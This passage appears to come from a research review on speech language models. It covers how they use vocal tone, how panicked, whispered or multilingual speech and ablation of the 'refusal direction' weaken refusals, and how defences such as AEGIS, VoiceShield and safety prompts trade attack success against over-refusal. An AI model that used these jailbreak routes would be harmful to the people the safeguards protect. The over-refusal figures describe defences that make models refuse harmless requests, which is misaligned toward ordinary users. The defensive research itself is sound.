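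Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the four systems' scores by only 0.04, while perfect decisions about what they already heard would add 0.28. The estimate for hearing is probably too low, because 247 of the 309 scored calls used recordings that no person had rated. A Gemini model had approved those recordings, and its ratings matched people's on only a third of the clips that both had rated. On 39 cues that people had confirmed, the leading systems recognised 35% and the volunteers 75%, after a correction for guessing. But the Gemini model had rejected most of those 39, so they are probably harder than average for a model. The systems' real hearing ability presumably lies between the two sets of results.

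The emotional recordings also came almost entirely from one synthetic voice. The highest-scoring system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, also showed the general benefit of hearing the audio on recordings that Mangla made himself, but he knew what the study was meant to show.

### Pain that only the voice reveals

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of people in actual pain. The 51 speakers read sentences unrelated to pain while holding a hand in water, some of it near freezing. They also rated their pain aloud from 1 to 10. The researchers asked seven models whether each speaker was in pain, and counted a rating of 4 or more as pain.

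The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the pain clips and on the no-pain clips, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. All seven models scored between 48.1% and 50.2% on the neutral sentences, and between 89.1% and 99.7% on the spoken ratings, where the words contain the answer. Giving the models a second clip of the same speaker for comparison, or 20 labelled examples, raised the score by at most six points.

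The voices contained limited evidence of pain. A conventional classifier using 88 measurements of each recording, such as loudness and pitch, reached 65.7%. Human listeners might not do very well on these clips either, so scoring at chance is a less serious failure here than it would be for a scream.

Some models could not reliably detect the relevant cues. One test used pairs of clips with exaggerated differences in pitch or loudness, which people told apart almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-Omni picked the higher-pitched clip 60% of the time and the louder one 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% and 96%, but it was no better at recognising pain.

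Giving the models the measurements as text helped a lot with one task, judging in which of two clips the same speaker was in more pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 52% with the audio alone to 82% with both the audio and the measurements. It reached 89% with the measurements alone, so including the recording lowered its score. The measurements didn't help with single recordings, perhaps because a loudness figure is hard to interpret if you don't know how loudly the person normally speaks.

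### When a written claim contradicts the voice

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* tested what six models do when text and voice disagree. The prompt included a typed statement that contradicted the recording, for example that the speaker was angry when the recorded actor sounded happy. The prompt also warned that the two might not match, but the models still followed the false statement about emotion 69% to 99% of the time.

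Qwen2-Audio named the emotion correctly for 100% of items when the statement was true and 33% when it was false. With no statement, it scored 54%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight emotions. The 100% is weak evidence that it used the audio, because it could copy the answer from the prompt. The 33% probably overstates how often it recognized the emotion in the voice despite a false statement. In trials with both text and audio, it followed the false statement 98.7% of the time, so it could have been right about the voice in at most 1.3% of them. The 33% presumably also includes trials with only text or only audio.

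The two models without Whisper-type encoders, Phi-4-multimodal and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, also followed the false statements, 93% and 78% of the time for emotion. But from the voice alone they named the emotion correctly only 13.5% and 9.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They may have followed the text because they could barely recognize emotion from the voice, so it remains unclear whether text dominance is specific to Whisper-type encoders.

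The sarcasm results have a similar problem. From the voice alone, the six models scored between 13.5% and 21.1% at judging whether a speaker was sincere or sarcastic, a category that also covered pacing. If a model can't recognise sarcasm, its errors don't show that it ignored the speaker's tone in favour of the words. The researchers also had doubts about the labels for these recordings and left the recordings out of their analysis of the models' internals.

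Speech models can follow the words in this way without any typed statement. Koduru and colleagues asked three of them to describe the tone of the recordings in seven speaking styles. When the sentence was "Go to hell!", the model Chroma called all seven versions angry, including the whispered and laughing ones. To measure this tendency, the researchers calculated how closely a model's descriptions depended on the words, $D_{\text{words}}$, and on the speaking style, $D_{\text{style}}$, and took the share due to the words:

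$$\frac{D_{\text{words}}}{D_{\text{words}} + D_{\text{style}}}.$$

Each $D$ is a mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ratio is near 1 for a model that follows the words and near 0 for one that follows the voice. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98, Chroma 0.84 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27. The measure is biased towards the words because there are many more sentences than styles. Grouping the sentences into seven clusters lowered the ratios to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02, without changing the order of the models.

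### Where the tone stops mattering

Several teams have trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to find out which layers retain information about the voice. Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case of a model that retains this information but doesn't use it. Koduru and colleagues' classifier identified the speaking style almost as well from every layer of the language model as from the encoder. Yet the model's own descriptions of the style were correct for only 19.7% of recordings, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The model recognised 1.2% of the whispers and did best on ordinary and carefully pronounced speech, possibly only because it often answered "neutral".

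Qwen2.5-Omni has a nearly identical encoder, but it described 53.7% of the styles correctly, including 94% of the whispers. The classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 74% inside its language model, so Qwen2.5-Omni retained slightly less of the information than Qwen2-Audio but used it far better. Koduru and colleagues think it used the information better because its developers also trained it to produce speech. That is plausible, but the two models also have different projectors, and comparing only two models isn't enough to establish the cause.

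Subtler cues fade earlier in the encoder. In the same Qwen2.5-Omni, Li, Dong and Vesal found that a classifier detected pain best from the encoder's first layer and less well from later ones. The actors' styles in Koduru and colleagues' recordings were most recognisable late in the encoder. Training on transcription may preserve a whisper, which changes how every word sounds, while discarding small differences in loudness that don't help to identify words.

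Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, found the same pattern with questions about pitch, emphasis and other properties of sound. They measured how much 19 open models gained from hearing the original recording rather than a synthetic voice reading its transcript. On questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the open models gained an average of 3 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 26. They then examined the internal workings of two of the open models. The table compares some of their results with those of the other two teams.

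| Task | Model | Best classifier | Model's own answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking style | Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| Speaking style | Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 53.7% | 14.3% |
| Pain | Qwen2.5-Omni | 74.1% | 49.8% | 50% |
| Which part is higher in pitch | Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 54.3% | 50% |
| Which part is higher in pitch | Gemma-4 12B | 97.9% | 49.4% | 50% |

A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the model could have used the information. Each classifier learned from labelled examples of its exact task, so it may pick up a pattern that the language model can't use. A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

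### Attempts to restore it

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, the researchers amplified the audio part of Qwen2-Audio's activations by a factor of up to five, but the model continued to follow the false statements. At the highest setting, its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 100% to 10%. The researchers also copied late activations back into early layers, a method that another team had reported as a fix for conflicts over words. It had no effect on conflicts over voice, but it also failed when they repeated the other team's task, so the result provides little evidence about how text dominance works.

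Weakening the text was more successful. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each word they process draw on earlier ones. Stopping the final answer from drawing on the false statement made no difference, because earlier layers had already copied the claim into the words of the question. The researchers then let the model answer in its own words and, in the middle layers, blocked every word it generated from drawing on the statement. The model named the false emotion in 38% of answers, down from 100%, and the true one in half. The test was small, with a margin of error from 21% to 57% on the 38% figure. The method suppresses true statements as well as false ones, so it is more useful for locating the problem than for fixing it.

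Koduru and colleagues tried to retrain Qwen2-Audio's projector to pass on more style and less content, but the model's reliance on words didn't change. They argue that a single linear layer can't separate style from content because of how the two overlap in the encoder's output.

Peng and colleagues came closest to fixing the problem. They trained small adapters in the layers of the language model where information about the sound was fading, using about 104,000 questions about recordings. On questions about patterns within a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 34% to 78% and Gemma-4 12B's from 35% to 66%. Scores on questions about the words changed by less than a point. The classifiers' accuracy at the last layer improved much less than the models' answers did, which suggests that the models had mainly learned to use information they already had. Some of the gain may also come from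 practice with the question formats, which were the same in training and testing.

Describing the sound in words also works, as the pain study found. In VoxParity, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right action on 40% of emotional calls when no rule linked the emotion to the action, and on 83% when it was given a stated rule and a written description of the caller's voice. That description came from the script used to generate the recording, so a real system would need to write its own. When Mangla had the model do this, it helped very little. The model's descriptions tended to understate the emotion, such as calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary", even though in most of these cases the model had picked the correct emotion from a list.

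### How could tone change refusals?

Some of the tone experiments found that models refused less often when the voice was panicked or angry, which is surprising if models make so little use of tone. Part of the explanation is that models do use some tones. Qwen2-Audio recognised over half of the actors' emotions when no text contradicted them, and the leading systems in VoxParity acted on almost all the alarm they heard. Panic might therefore affect refusals simply because the model understands that the speaker is panicking. In VoxParity the right response to alarm was to protect the caller, but when the request is harmful, alarm could push a model towards either helping or caution.

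Tone might also change a model's internal state without the model identifying the tone. The best example is whispering, which got past Qwen2-Audio's refusals far more often than neutral speech in Qian and Li's test. Yet the same model hardly ever recognised the whispers in Koduru and colleagues' recordings. Information about style persists through all the model's layers, so it could influence a refusal even if the model never identifies the tone. Qian and Li also found that panicked speech moved the model's activations away from refusal.

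There are signs in other models that sound can change an answer without carrying any meaning. Given only the text of the neutral sentences, OpenAI's gpt-realtime said that the speaker was in pain 6.3% of the time. Given recordings of people who were not in pain, it said so 85.0% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 49.6%, so it must have said the same of about

$$2 \times 49.6 - (100 - 85.0) \approx 84\%$$

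of the people who were. Hearing a voice changed its answer enormously, and the pain in the voice made no difference. Savoldi and colleagues similarly found that adding a silent clip to a typed request made most open models less safe. Both examples compare audio with no audio, though, and a difference between two tones may matter much less.

A model's refusal could also be easier to change than its description of the speaker's tone. Suppose a model scores refusing only 0.4 higher than complying, but scores "neutral" 3 higher than "panicked" when describing the voice. If a panicked voice raised the scores for complying and for "panicked" by 0.5 each, the model would comply but still call the voice "neutral". There is little direct evidence for this. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found that models often recognised that a request was harmful and helped anyway, but they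 didn't compare different tones of voice.

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, a small model refused 83% of harmful requests in speech and 88% in text after 8,000 steps of adapter training. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 36% in speech and 75% in text, where guessing would score about 25%. Refusal had carried over to speech far better than question answering. However, a model that refuses most things it can't understand would produce the same figures, and the comparison included no harmless requests to rule that out.

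The simplest explanation is that tone mostly has little effect on refusals. Feng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found almost no effect in Qwen2-Audio, as did Yu and colleagues in GPT-4o. Only Qian and Li's unconfirmed result for Qwen2-Audio shows a strong effect in a model that otherwise seems to ignore tone. The rise in MiniCPM-o-2.6's unsafe responses to strong anger is harder to dismiss, because there are hints that models in this family use the sound of the speech. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that a MiniCPM-o model scored 27 points higher on one set of questions with recordings than with text alone, though part of the gain came from how it formatted its answers.

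These explanations seem most plausible in combination, with a small effect in most models and a larger one in a few whose internal states shift with the sound. A test could give one model the same recordings of harmful requests twice, once asking it to name the tone and once letting it respond. If panic raises compliance only when the model recognizes it, compliance should rise mainly on recordings that the model labels correctly. If the sound shifts the model's internal state without being recognized, compliance should rise about as much on panicked recordings that the model calls neutral. Repeating the test with Peng and colleagues' adapters would show whether learning to use tone makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak through tone.

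## Defences, their costs and what developers test

A speech model may comply with a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but did not refuse. These failures need different remedies, so researchers have started to examine the internal workings of speech models to find where refusal fails.

### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of text models. At a given layer, take a model's average activations on harmful requests, $\mu_H$, and on harmless ones, $\mu_B$. The difference between them, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction:

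$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, subtract the part of $x$ that points along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r.$$

When researchers removed the internal direction linked to refusal throughout each chat model, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

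Treating refusal as a single direction in a model's activations is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to a lack of ability or missing details. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

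### Refusal happens mostly in the language model

In a speech model, the audio components might learn to flag harmful speech, or the language model might do all the work once the words reach it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this on five models. They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, and had a synthetic voice read them all. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing from the scores $z_t$ it gave to possible first words of its answer:

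$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusing}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{complying}} e^{z_t}.$$

The refusing words include "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the complying ones include "Sure" and "Here". A positive $G$ means the model leans towards refusing.

Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 6.85 on harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of 28 in the language model lowered this average by 7.10, to just below zero, whereas removing the corresponding direction from the projector's output lowered it by only 0.013. The model was certainly using the audio, because silencing the encoder lowered the average by 4.7. In the other four models, too, the language model's layers mattered far more than the point where the audio enters.

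The direction also seems to come largely from text. Foo and Lee calculated it from typed requests and removed it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech. The effect was 99% as large as when they removed a direction calculated from speech. This may explain why refusals carry over so well to clearly read English. It also suggests that a panicked voice, if it weakens refusal, does so by changing activations in the language model, not by evading a separate check in the audio components. But Foo and Lee could have missed such a check if it was spread over many directions.

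Part of the effect probably reflects phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. The effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when the harmless requests were also worded naturally. A change in the likely first word doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. Foo and Lee didn't vary the speaker's emotion or language.

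### What panic does to the refusal direction

Qian and Li did vary the delivery. In Qwen2-Audio, the value fell from +0.42 to −0.31 with a panicked voice, −0.24 with a commanding voice and −0.18 with fast speech, so all three moved the model's activations away from refusal. The commanding voice caused a larger shift than fast speech but succeeded on 29 requests rather than 32, so the size of the shift didn't predict success exactly. The shifts also come from a separate set of 200 examples, so they can't be matched to individual successes.

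Qian and Li then looked for the part of the model responsible. Each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from earlier in the input. The researchers ranked the heads by multiplying how well a classifier could predict refusal from a head's activations by how much panic changed that head's alignment with refusal. They replaced the activations of the top-ranked head, in layer 14, with ones from harmless inputs. This made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements made little difference. Qian and Li give no rates for this experiment.

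The description of the model may also contain an error. Qian and Li ranked 784 attention heads, 28 in each of 28 layers. In a model with 28 heads per layer, the length of the vectors would normally be divisible by 28, but Qwen2-Audio's projector gives the language model vectors of 4,096 numbers, which isn't. The figures may belong to another Qwen model. The analyses are too incomplete to show how panic weakens refusal.

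### Risk that doesn't lead to refusal

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested whether models fail to detect the harm in audio jailbreaks that succeed. For six open models, they collected harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had drawn safe ones. At each layer, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart and estimated the probability of words that begin a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, the classifier became more accurate in the middle and late layers, but the probability of refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern, which Liao and colleagues call the risk-to-refusal gap.

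The method partly explains the low probability of refusal. The researchers selected harmful recordings that the model had answered, so signs of refusal were likely to be rare. They also averaged the probability over the whole answer, which lowers it because words like "Sorry" normally appear only at the start.

Jailbreak recordings can contain distortion, several speakers or elaborate wording, and an accurate classifier could be recognising those instead of harm. Even a classifier that detects harm may use information that has little effect on whether the model refuses. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction there had about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. A better test of the gap is whether a defence can use the risk signal to restore refusals.

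### A gate that switches on refusal

AEGIS, the defence that Liao and colleagues built, leaves the original model unchanged and adds two small components. The gate is a small network that reads the activation at the end of the input in one middle layer and produces a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, adapters in the later layers change the activation $h$ at each of those layers:

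$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h)).$$

$A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The system raises $\alpha$ until the output meets a test for refusal. Harmless requests should score below the threshold and pass through unchanged.

Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on spoken jailbreaks from AJailBench, JALMBench and SACRED-Bench, which uses dialogues between several speakers. When training included other examples from the same collection, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When training excluded the tested collection, the share fell to 2.6%, which is a better guide to how AEGIS would handle unfamiliar attacks.

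Some results were weaker than the 2.6% average. When AJailBench was left out of training, Voxtral Small's unsafe rate on that collection fell only from 18.9% to 10.3%. When JALMBench was left out, the model's unsafe rate on it fell from 22.8% to 13.2%. In both cases, more than half of the previously successful attacks still worked.

The defence noticeably increased over-refusal, although Liao and colleagues describe the increase as marginal. On a spoken version of XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the six models refused an average of 16.9% of requests before the defence was added and 23.2% afterwards. Gemma 4's rate roughly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%, and Voxtral Small's more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%. Everyday requests would presumably trigger fewer refusals than XSTest does. The researchers didn't measure whether the defence made answers to harmless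 requests less useful.

Liao and colleagues included multilingual attacks in their tests but give no separate results for them, and they don't list tone or accent among the things they tested. If the gate detects harmful meaning, it should also work on a harmful request spoken in a panicked voice. But it might miss a plainly worded harmful request in an unusual voice if it instead detects the style of the jailbreaks in its training data.

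AEGIS also wasn't tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker would look for recordings that the gate scores as harmless, because these leave the adapters switched off. AEGIS needs access to a model's internals, so the developer of a commercial model could use it, but outside researchers couldn't test it on that model.

### Seven defences on one model

Liao and colleagues also compared AEGIS with six other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the rate of unsafe responses on each collection and the percentage-point change in over-refusal. The AEGIS figures come from collections left out of its training.

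| Defence | Method | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Whisper | Transcribe the speech first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.40 |
| Safety prompt | Add a written warning | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.00 |
| ALMGuard | Add a sound designed to trigger refusal | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.00 |
| SARSteer | Push activations towards refusal | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.60 |
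| RRS | Retrain the internal representations | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | +11.33 |
| OmniSteer | Additional safety training | 12.21% | 17.02% | 42.96% | +0.80 |
| AEGIS | Gate and adapters | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.30 |

SARSteer pushes a model towards refusal indiscriminately, so the model also refuses more harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of the harmless XSTest requests without SARSteer and 78.4% with it. AEGIS uses a gate to reduce this problem. When the researchers left its adapters on for every request, over-refusal rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points with the gate.

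AEGIS's lead over the other defences may be exaggerated. Four of them made Qwen2-Audio clearly less safe on JALMBench, which is surprising for methods meant to improve safety. Liao and colleagues ran all the other defences themselves, and settings better suited to each might have given better results.

### An input filter and a warning

Feng and colleagues tested two simpler defences against the attacks in their survey of audio jailbreaks. One is VoiceShield, a classifier based on Whisper that blocks requests it classifies as malicious before they reach the model. The other is a prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The rates are averages over ten open models.

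| | No defence | VoiceShield | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Speaker and language changes, 20 attempts | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal changes, 20 attempts | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average attack success | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
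| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield works well against conventional jailbreaks read aloud but barely reduces the success of repeated attempts with different speakers and languages. Most of the recordings in those attempts were not in English, so the classifier may have missed harmful requests in other languages. But it also did little against signal changes, where all the recordings were in English.

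Repetition helps to explain both results. Suppose 3 of an attacker's 20 recordings would get a harmful answer, and the filter has a 50% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%.$$

A filter that stops half of all successful recordings would therefore stop only one in eight of these requests. The prompt did better, probably because it made the models so much less likely to comply that few of the 20 recordings could succeed.

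Both defences made the models less useful to ordinary users. The VoiceShield filter blocked about one in six of the harmless requests that the models would otherwise have answered, and the prompt stopped the models from answering about one in three. Relative to the protection they gave, the two defences caused nearly the same increase in refusals of harmless requests, although Feng and colleagues call the filter more precise. For each point that average attack success fell, these refusals rose by 1.7 points with the filter and 1.6 points with the prompt.

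The harmless requests came from JailbreakBench, which matches them in topic to its harmful ones, so everyday requests would probably be refused less often. The filter takes only 0.14 seconds per request, and blocking a request saves the time the model would have spent answering it. Feng and colleagues didn't test the filter and the prompt together. Each was strong where the other was weaker, so combining them might stop more attacks but would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

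### Asking the model to check what it heard

The prompt in *SpeechJBB* is meant for requests that mix languages or contain invented words. It tells the model to reconstruct the request in English and confirm what the speaker wants before answering. The table shows how the nine models as a group, and five of them individually, responded with and without the prompt. The rates are averages over all languages and mixtures.

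| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Carried out harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1% → 9.7% | 10.8% → 89.3% | 83.8% → 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% → 7.7% | 21.5% → 38.8% | 75.8% → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.6% → 3.3% | 19.0% → 62.1% | 74.9% → 14.1% |
| SALMONN | 17.7% → 30.8% | 65.0% → 71.8% | 20.7% → 19.1% |
| Voxtral | 48.3% → 21.8% | 7.2% → 69.0% | 83.4% → 22.0% |
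| Average of all nine | 18.4% → 12.5% | 25.7% → 59.1% | 63.9% → 19.0% |

The prompt made GPT-4o almost useless without making it much safer. With the prompt, it refused 89.3% of harmless requests and 88.2% of harmful ones, so it no longer distinguished between them. Voxtral became much safer but also stopped carrying out most harmless requests. Gemini and SALMONN complied with more harmful requests than before.

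The test itself may have caused some of the lost answers. When a model asks the speaker a question to confirm a request, nobody is there to reply, and the judge may count the question as a deflection. In a real conversation, the question would only delay the answer by a few seconds. This could explain some of the 25-point rise in Gemini's deflections of harmless requests, but it can't explain GPT-4o's results, because most of GPT-4o's lost answers became refusals.

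The prompt still helped when recordings contained invented words. In *SpeechJBB*, adding it to the test with these recordings lowered the nine models' average compliance from 24.6% to 15.2%, a larger drop than without invented words, and raised GPT-4o's refusals from 67.7% to 75.7%. The paper reports that invented words can undermine the prompt, because GPT-4o and Gemini refused less often with both than with neither, but that comparison changes two things at once. With invented words, the prompt would presumably still make models refuse just as many harmless requests.

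Roh and colleagues tried a different prompt that gave three examples of harmful questions and suitable refusals, translated into the language of the recording. They tested it on four models, using German and Italian speech with the reverberation that had raised attack success most.

| Model | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON | 44.7% → 30.5% | 31.3% → 18.8% |
| MiniCPM | 22.9% → 25.4% | 47.1% → 48.1% |
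| Qwen2-Audio | 57.8% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 44.3% |
| Ultravox | 47.8% → 30.4% | 39.3% → 19.4% |

The average fell from about 43% to 34%. (The 19.9-point fall in Italian is listed under Qwen2-Audio in the paper's text but under Ultravox in its table.) Roh and colleagues didn't test the prompt on harmless requests, so its effect on them is unknown. The size of its benefit is also uncertain, because they checked their judge's verdicts by hand only for speech with echo, not reverberation.

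Safety prompts may work poorly on Qwen2-Audio in particular. Roh and colleagues' prompt lowered its jailbreak rate by only five or six points, and Liao and colleagues found that a safety prompt made it less safe on JALMBench.

### Listening for an unusual voice

Qian and Li's pilot defence, Pro-Guard, combines the risk in a request's words, how unusual the delivery is, and signs of risk in the model's processing or its answer. They tested two versions of it and three defences from other teams on Qwen2-Audio. As in their attack experiment, they counted an attack as successful if any of the request's six recordings worked. They measured false refusals on 500 harmless emotional recordings.

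| Defence | Attack success | False refusals | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | – | – |
| Added noise | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.05 s |
| Immune | 12.6% | 4.6% | 0.35 s |
| SmoothGuard | 9.5% | 4.0% | 0.42 s |
| Pro-Guard, simpler version | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.18 s |
| Pro-Guard, full version | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.28 s |

False refusals are far less common than in Feng and colleagues' tests. But the harmless requests were different, and harmless requests are much easier to let through when they don't resemble harmful ones. The simpler version also uses Llama Guard 3, one of the three judges used to decide whether an attack had succeeded, which gave the defence an advantage in the evaluation. The full version needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to its first word, which some commercial services don't provide.

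When Qian and Li let attackers adapt to Pro-Guard, the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to the low teens. They consider the results pilot evidence and don't claim the defence is ready for use.

Pro-Guard's check of the words contributed most, since removing it raised attack success more than removing the check for unusual delivery. This makes sense because the words were openly harmful and only the voice had changed. It is less clear why adding moderate noise cut attack success by two-thirds, since it shouldn't hide a speaker's panic. Cheng and colleagues also found that white noise made Qwen2-Audio safer. The noise may have covered up fine details in the synthetic sound that helped the panicked recordings work, or it may have made the requests harder to understand.

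A filter that treats unusual delivery as suspicious could harm people who speak unusually for other reasons. The test recordings were emotional, but Qian and Li don't mention including people who stutter or have slurred speech. A frightened person asking for urgent help could also trigger the filter, and a wrong refusal might be dangerous for them.

### What transcribing first removes

Transcribing speech before it reaches the model should remove nearly all of the effect that Qian and Li found with panicked speech, whatever its cause. In their test, typed requests succeeded no more often than neutral speech, and Qian and Li had excluded recordings whose transcripts didn't match the intended wording.

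Transcription can also stop attacks that depend on how a recording is put together. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, transcription lowered the unsafe rate on dialogues with several speakers from 42.5% to 3.2%, with hardly any increase in over-refusal. But it made no real difference on AJailBench and nearly doubled the unsafe rate on JALMBench. The increase on JALMBench may have occurred because Whisper correctly transcribed requests that Qwen2-Audio had previously not complied with only because it misheard them.

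The transcript still contains the translation, the fictional story or the mixture of languages. Audio Flamingo 3 worked from its own transcripts in *SpeechJBB* and still complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests. Transcription also introduces errors, which are more frequent for some languages and speakers than for others. Whisper, for example, sometimes invents sentences during silences.

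For ordinary users, the main drawback of a cascade is that it loses information in the sound, such as a caller gasping or a medical monitor beeping, which should sometimes change what the system does. A developer could avoid this by checking a transcript for harmful requests while still giving the model the audio. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, running a moderation filter over the transcript. A panicked voice should not affect a filter that checks only words, but the filter would need to work in every language the model understands.

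### Training on varied speech

Two papers recommend changing the training data, but neither tested its proposal. Qian and Li want developers to include the same requests spoken in different tones, and *SpeechJBB* suggests safety training on speech in other languages and in mixtures of languages.

In earlier work, according to Feng and colleagues' survey, one team made a speech model safer than standard training did by training it on recordings with specially computed noise. Another team had too few harmful recordings, so it trained models on artificial versions of the internal representations that such recordings would produce. Neither method covers a frightened voice or a sentence that mixes German and Italian.

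Some evidence suggests that training could help. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, the small model refused spoken requests almost as often as typed ones after enough training of the whole model. Foo and Lee's results suggest that speech models inherit much of their refusal behaviour from text, so adding more languages to the text safety training might also improve refusals of spoken requests. However, AEGIS had uneven results on attacks left out of its training, so a model may learn to refuse only the kinds of recording it was trained on.

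A useful test would train a model on requests in some tones and languages and then measure its refusals in others. The training would also need harmless requests in the same voices, or the model could learn to refuse anyone who sounds upset.

### What developers test

Independent evidence about defences comes almost entirely from open models. Feng and colleagues tested no commercial systems, and researchers can't test methods that change a model's internals without access to those internals. *SpeechJBB* added its prompt to GPT-4o and Gemini, but that doesn't measure how well the companies' own defences work. To judge those defences, outsiders depend largely on what developers publish.

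OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports how well refusals carried over from text to speech and whether they varied between voices. Those voices all spoke English, so the comparison can't show whether refusals held up in other languages. The card gives only anecdotes about noise and interruptions, and no measurements for emotional tone.

These results are also two years old, and GPT-4o is no longer OpenAI's newest voice system. In GPT-Live, a refusal might come from the voice model or from the separate model that handles harder questions, and an interruption could come while one model is waiting for the other. In its card for GPT-Live, OpenAI is cautious about how far its synthetic tests apply to real users. None of the refusal experiments described so far includes results for GPT-Live.

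Other developers often publish less, and most of the speech models that Savoldi and colleagues surveyed had no documented safety evaluation in any identified language.

Outside researchers have tested some recent commercial systems, but not always for refusals. Mangla's benchmark included Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, but a system could do well on that test and still comply with a harmful request spoken in a panicked voice, or refuse a harmless one.

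Developers are better placed than outsiders to fill these gaps. They can record which component refused a request and what audio it had received. They can also test the same harmful and harmless requests in several tones and languages, with and without each defence, and publish attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts.
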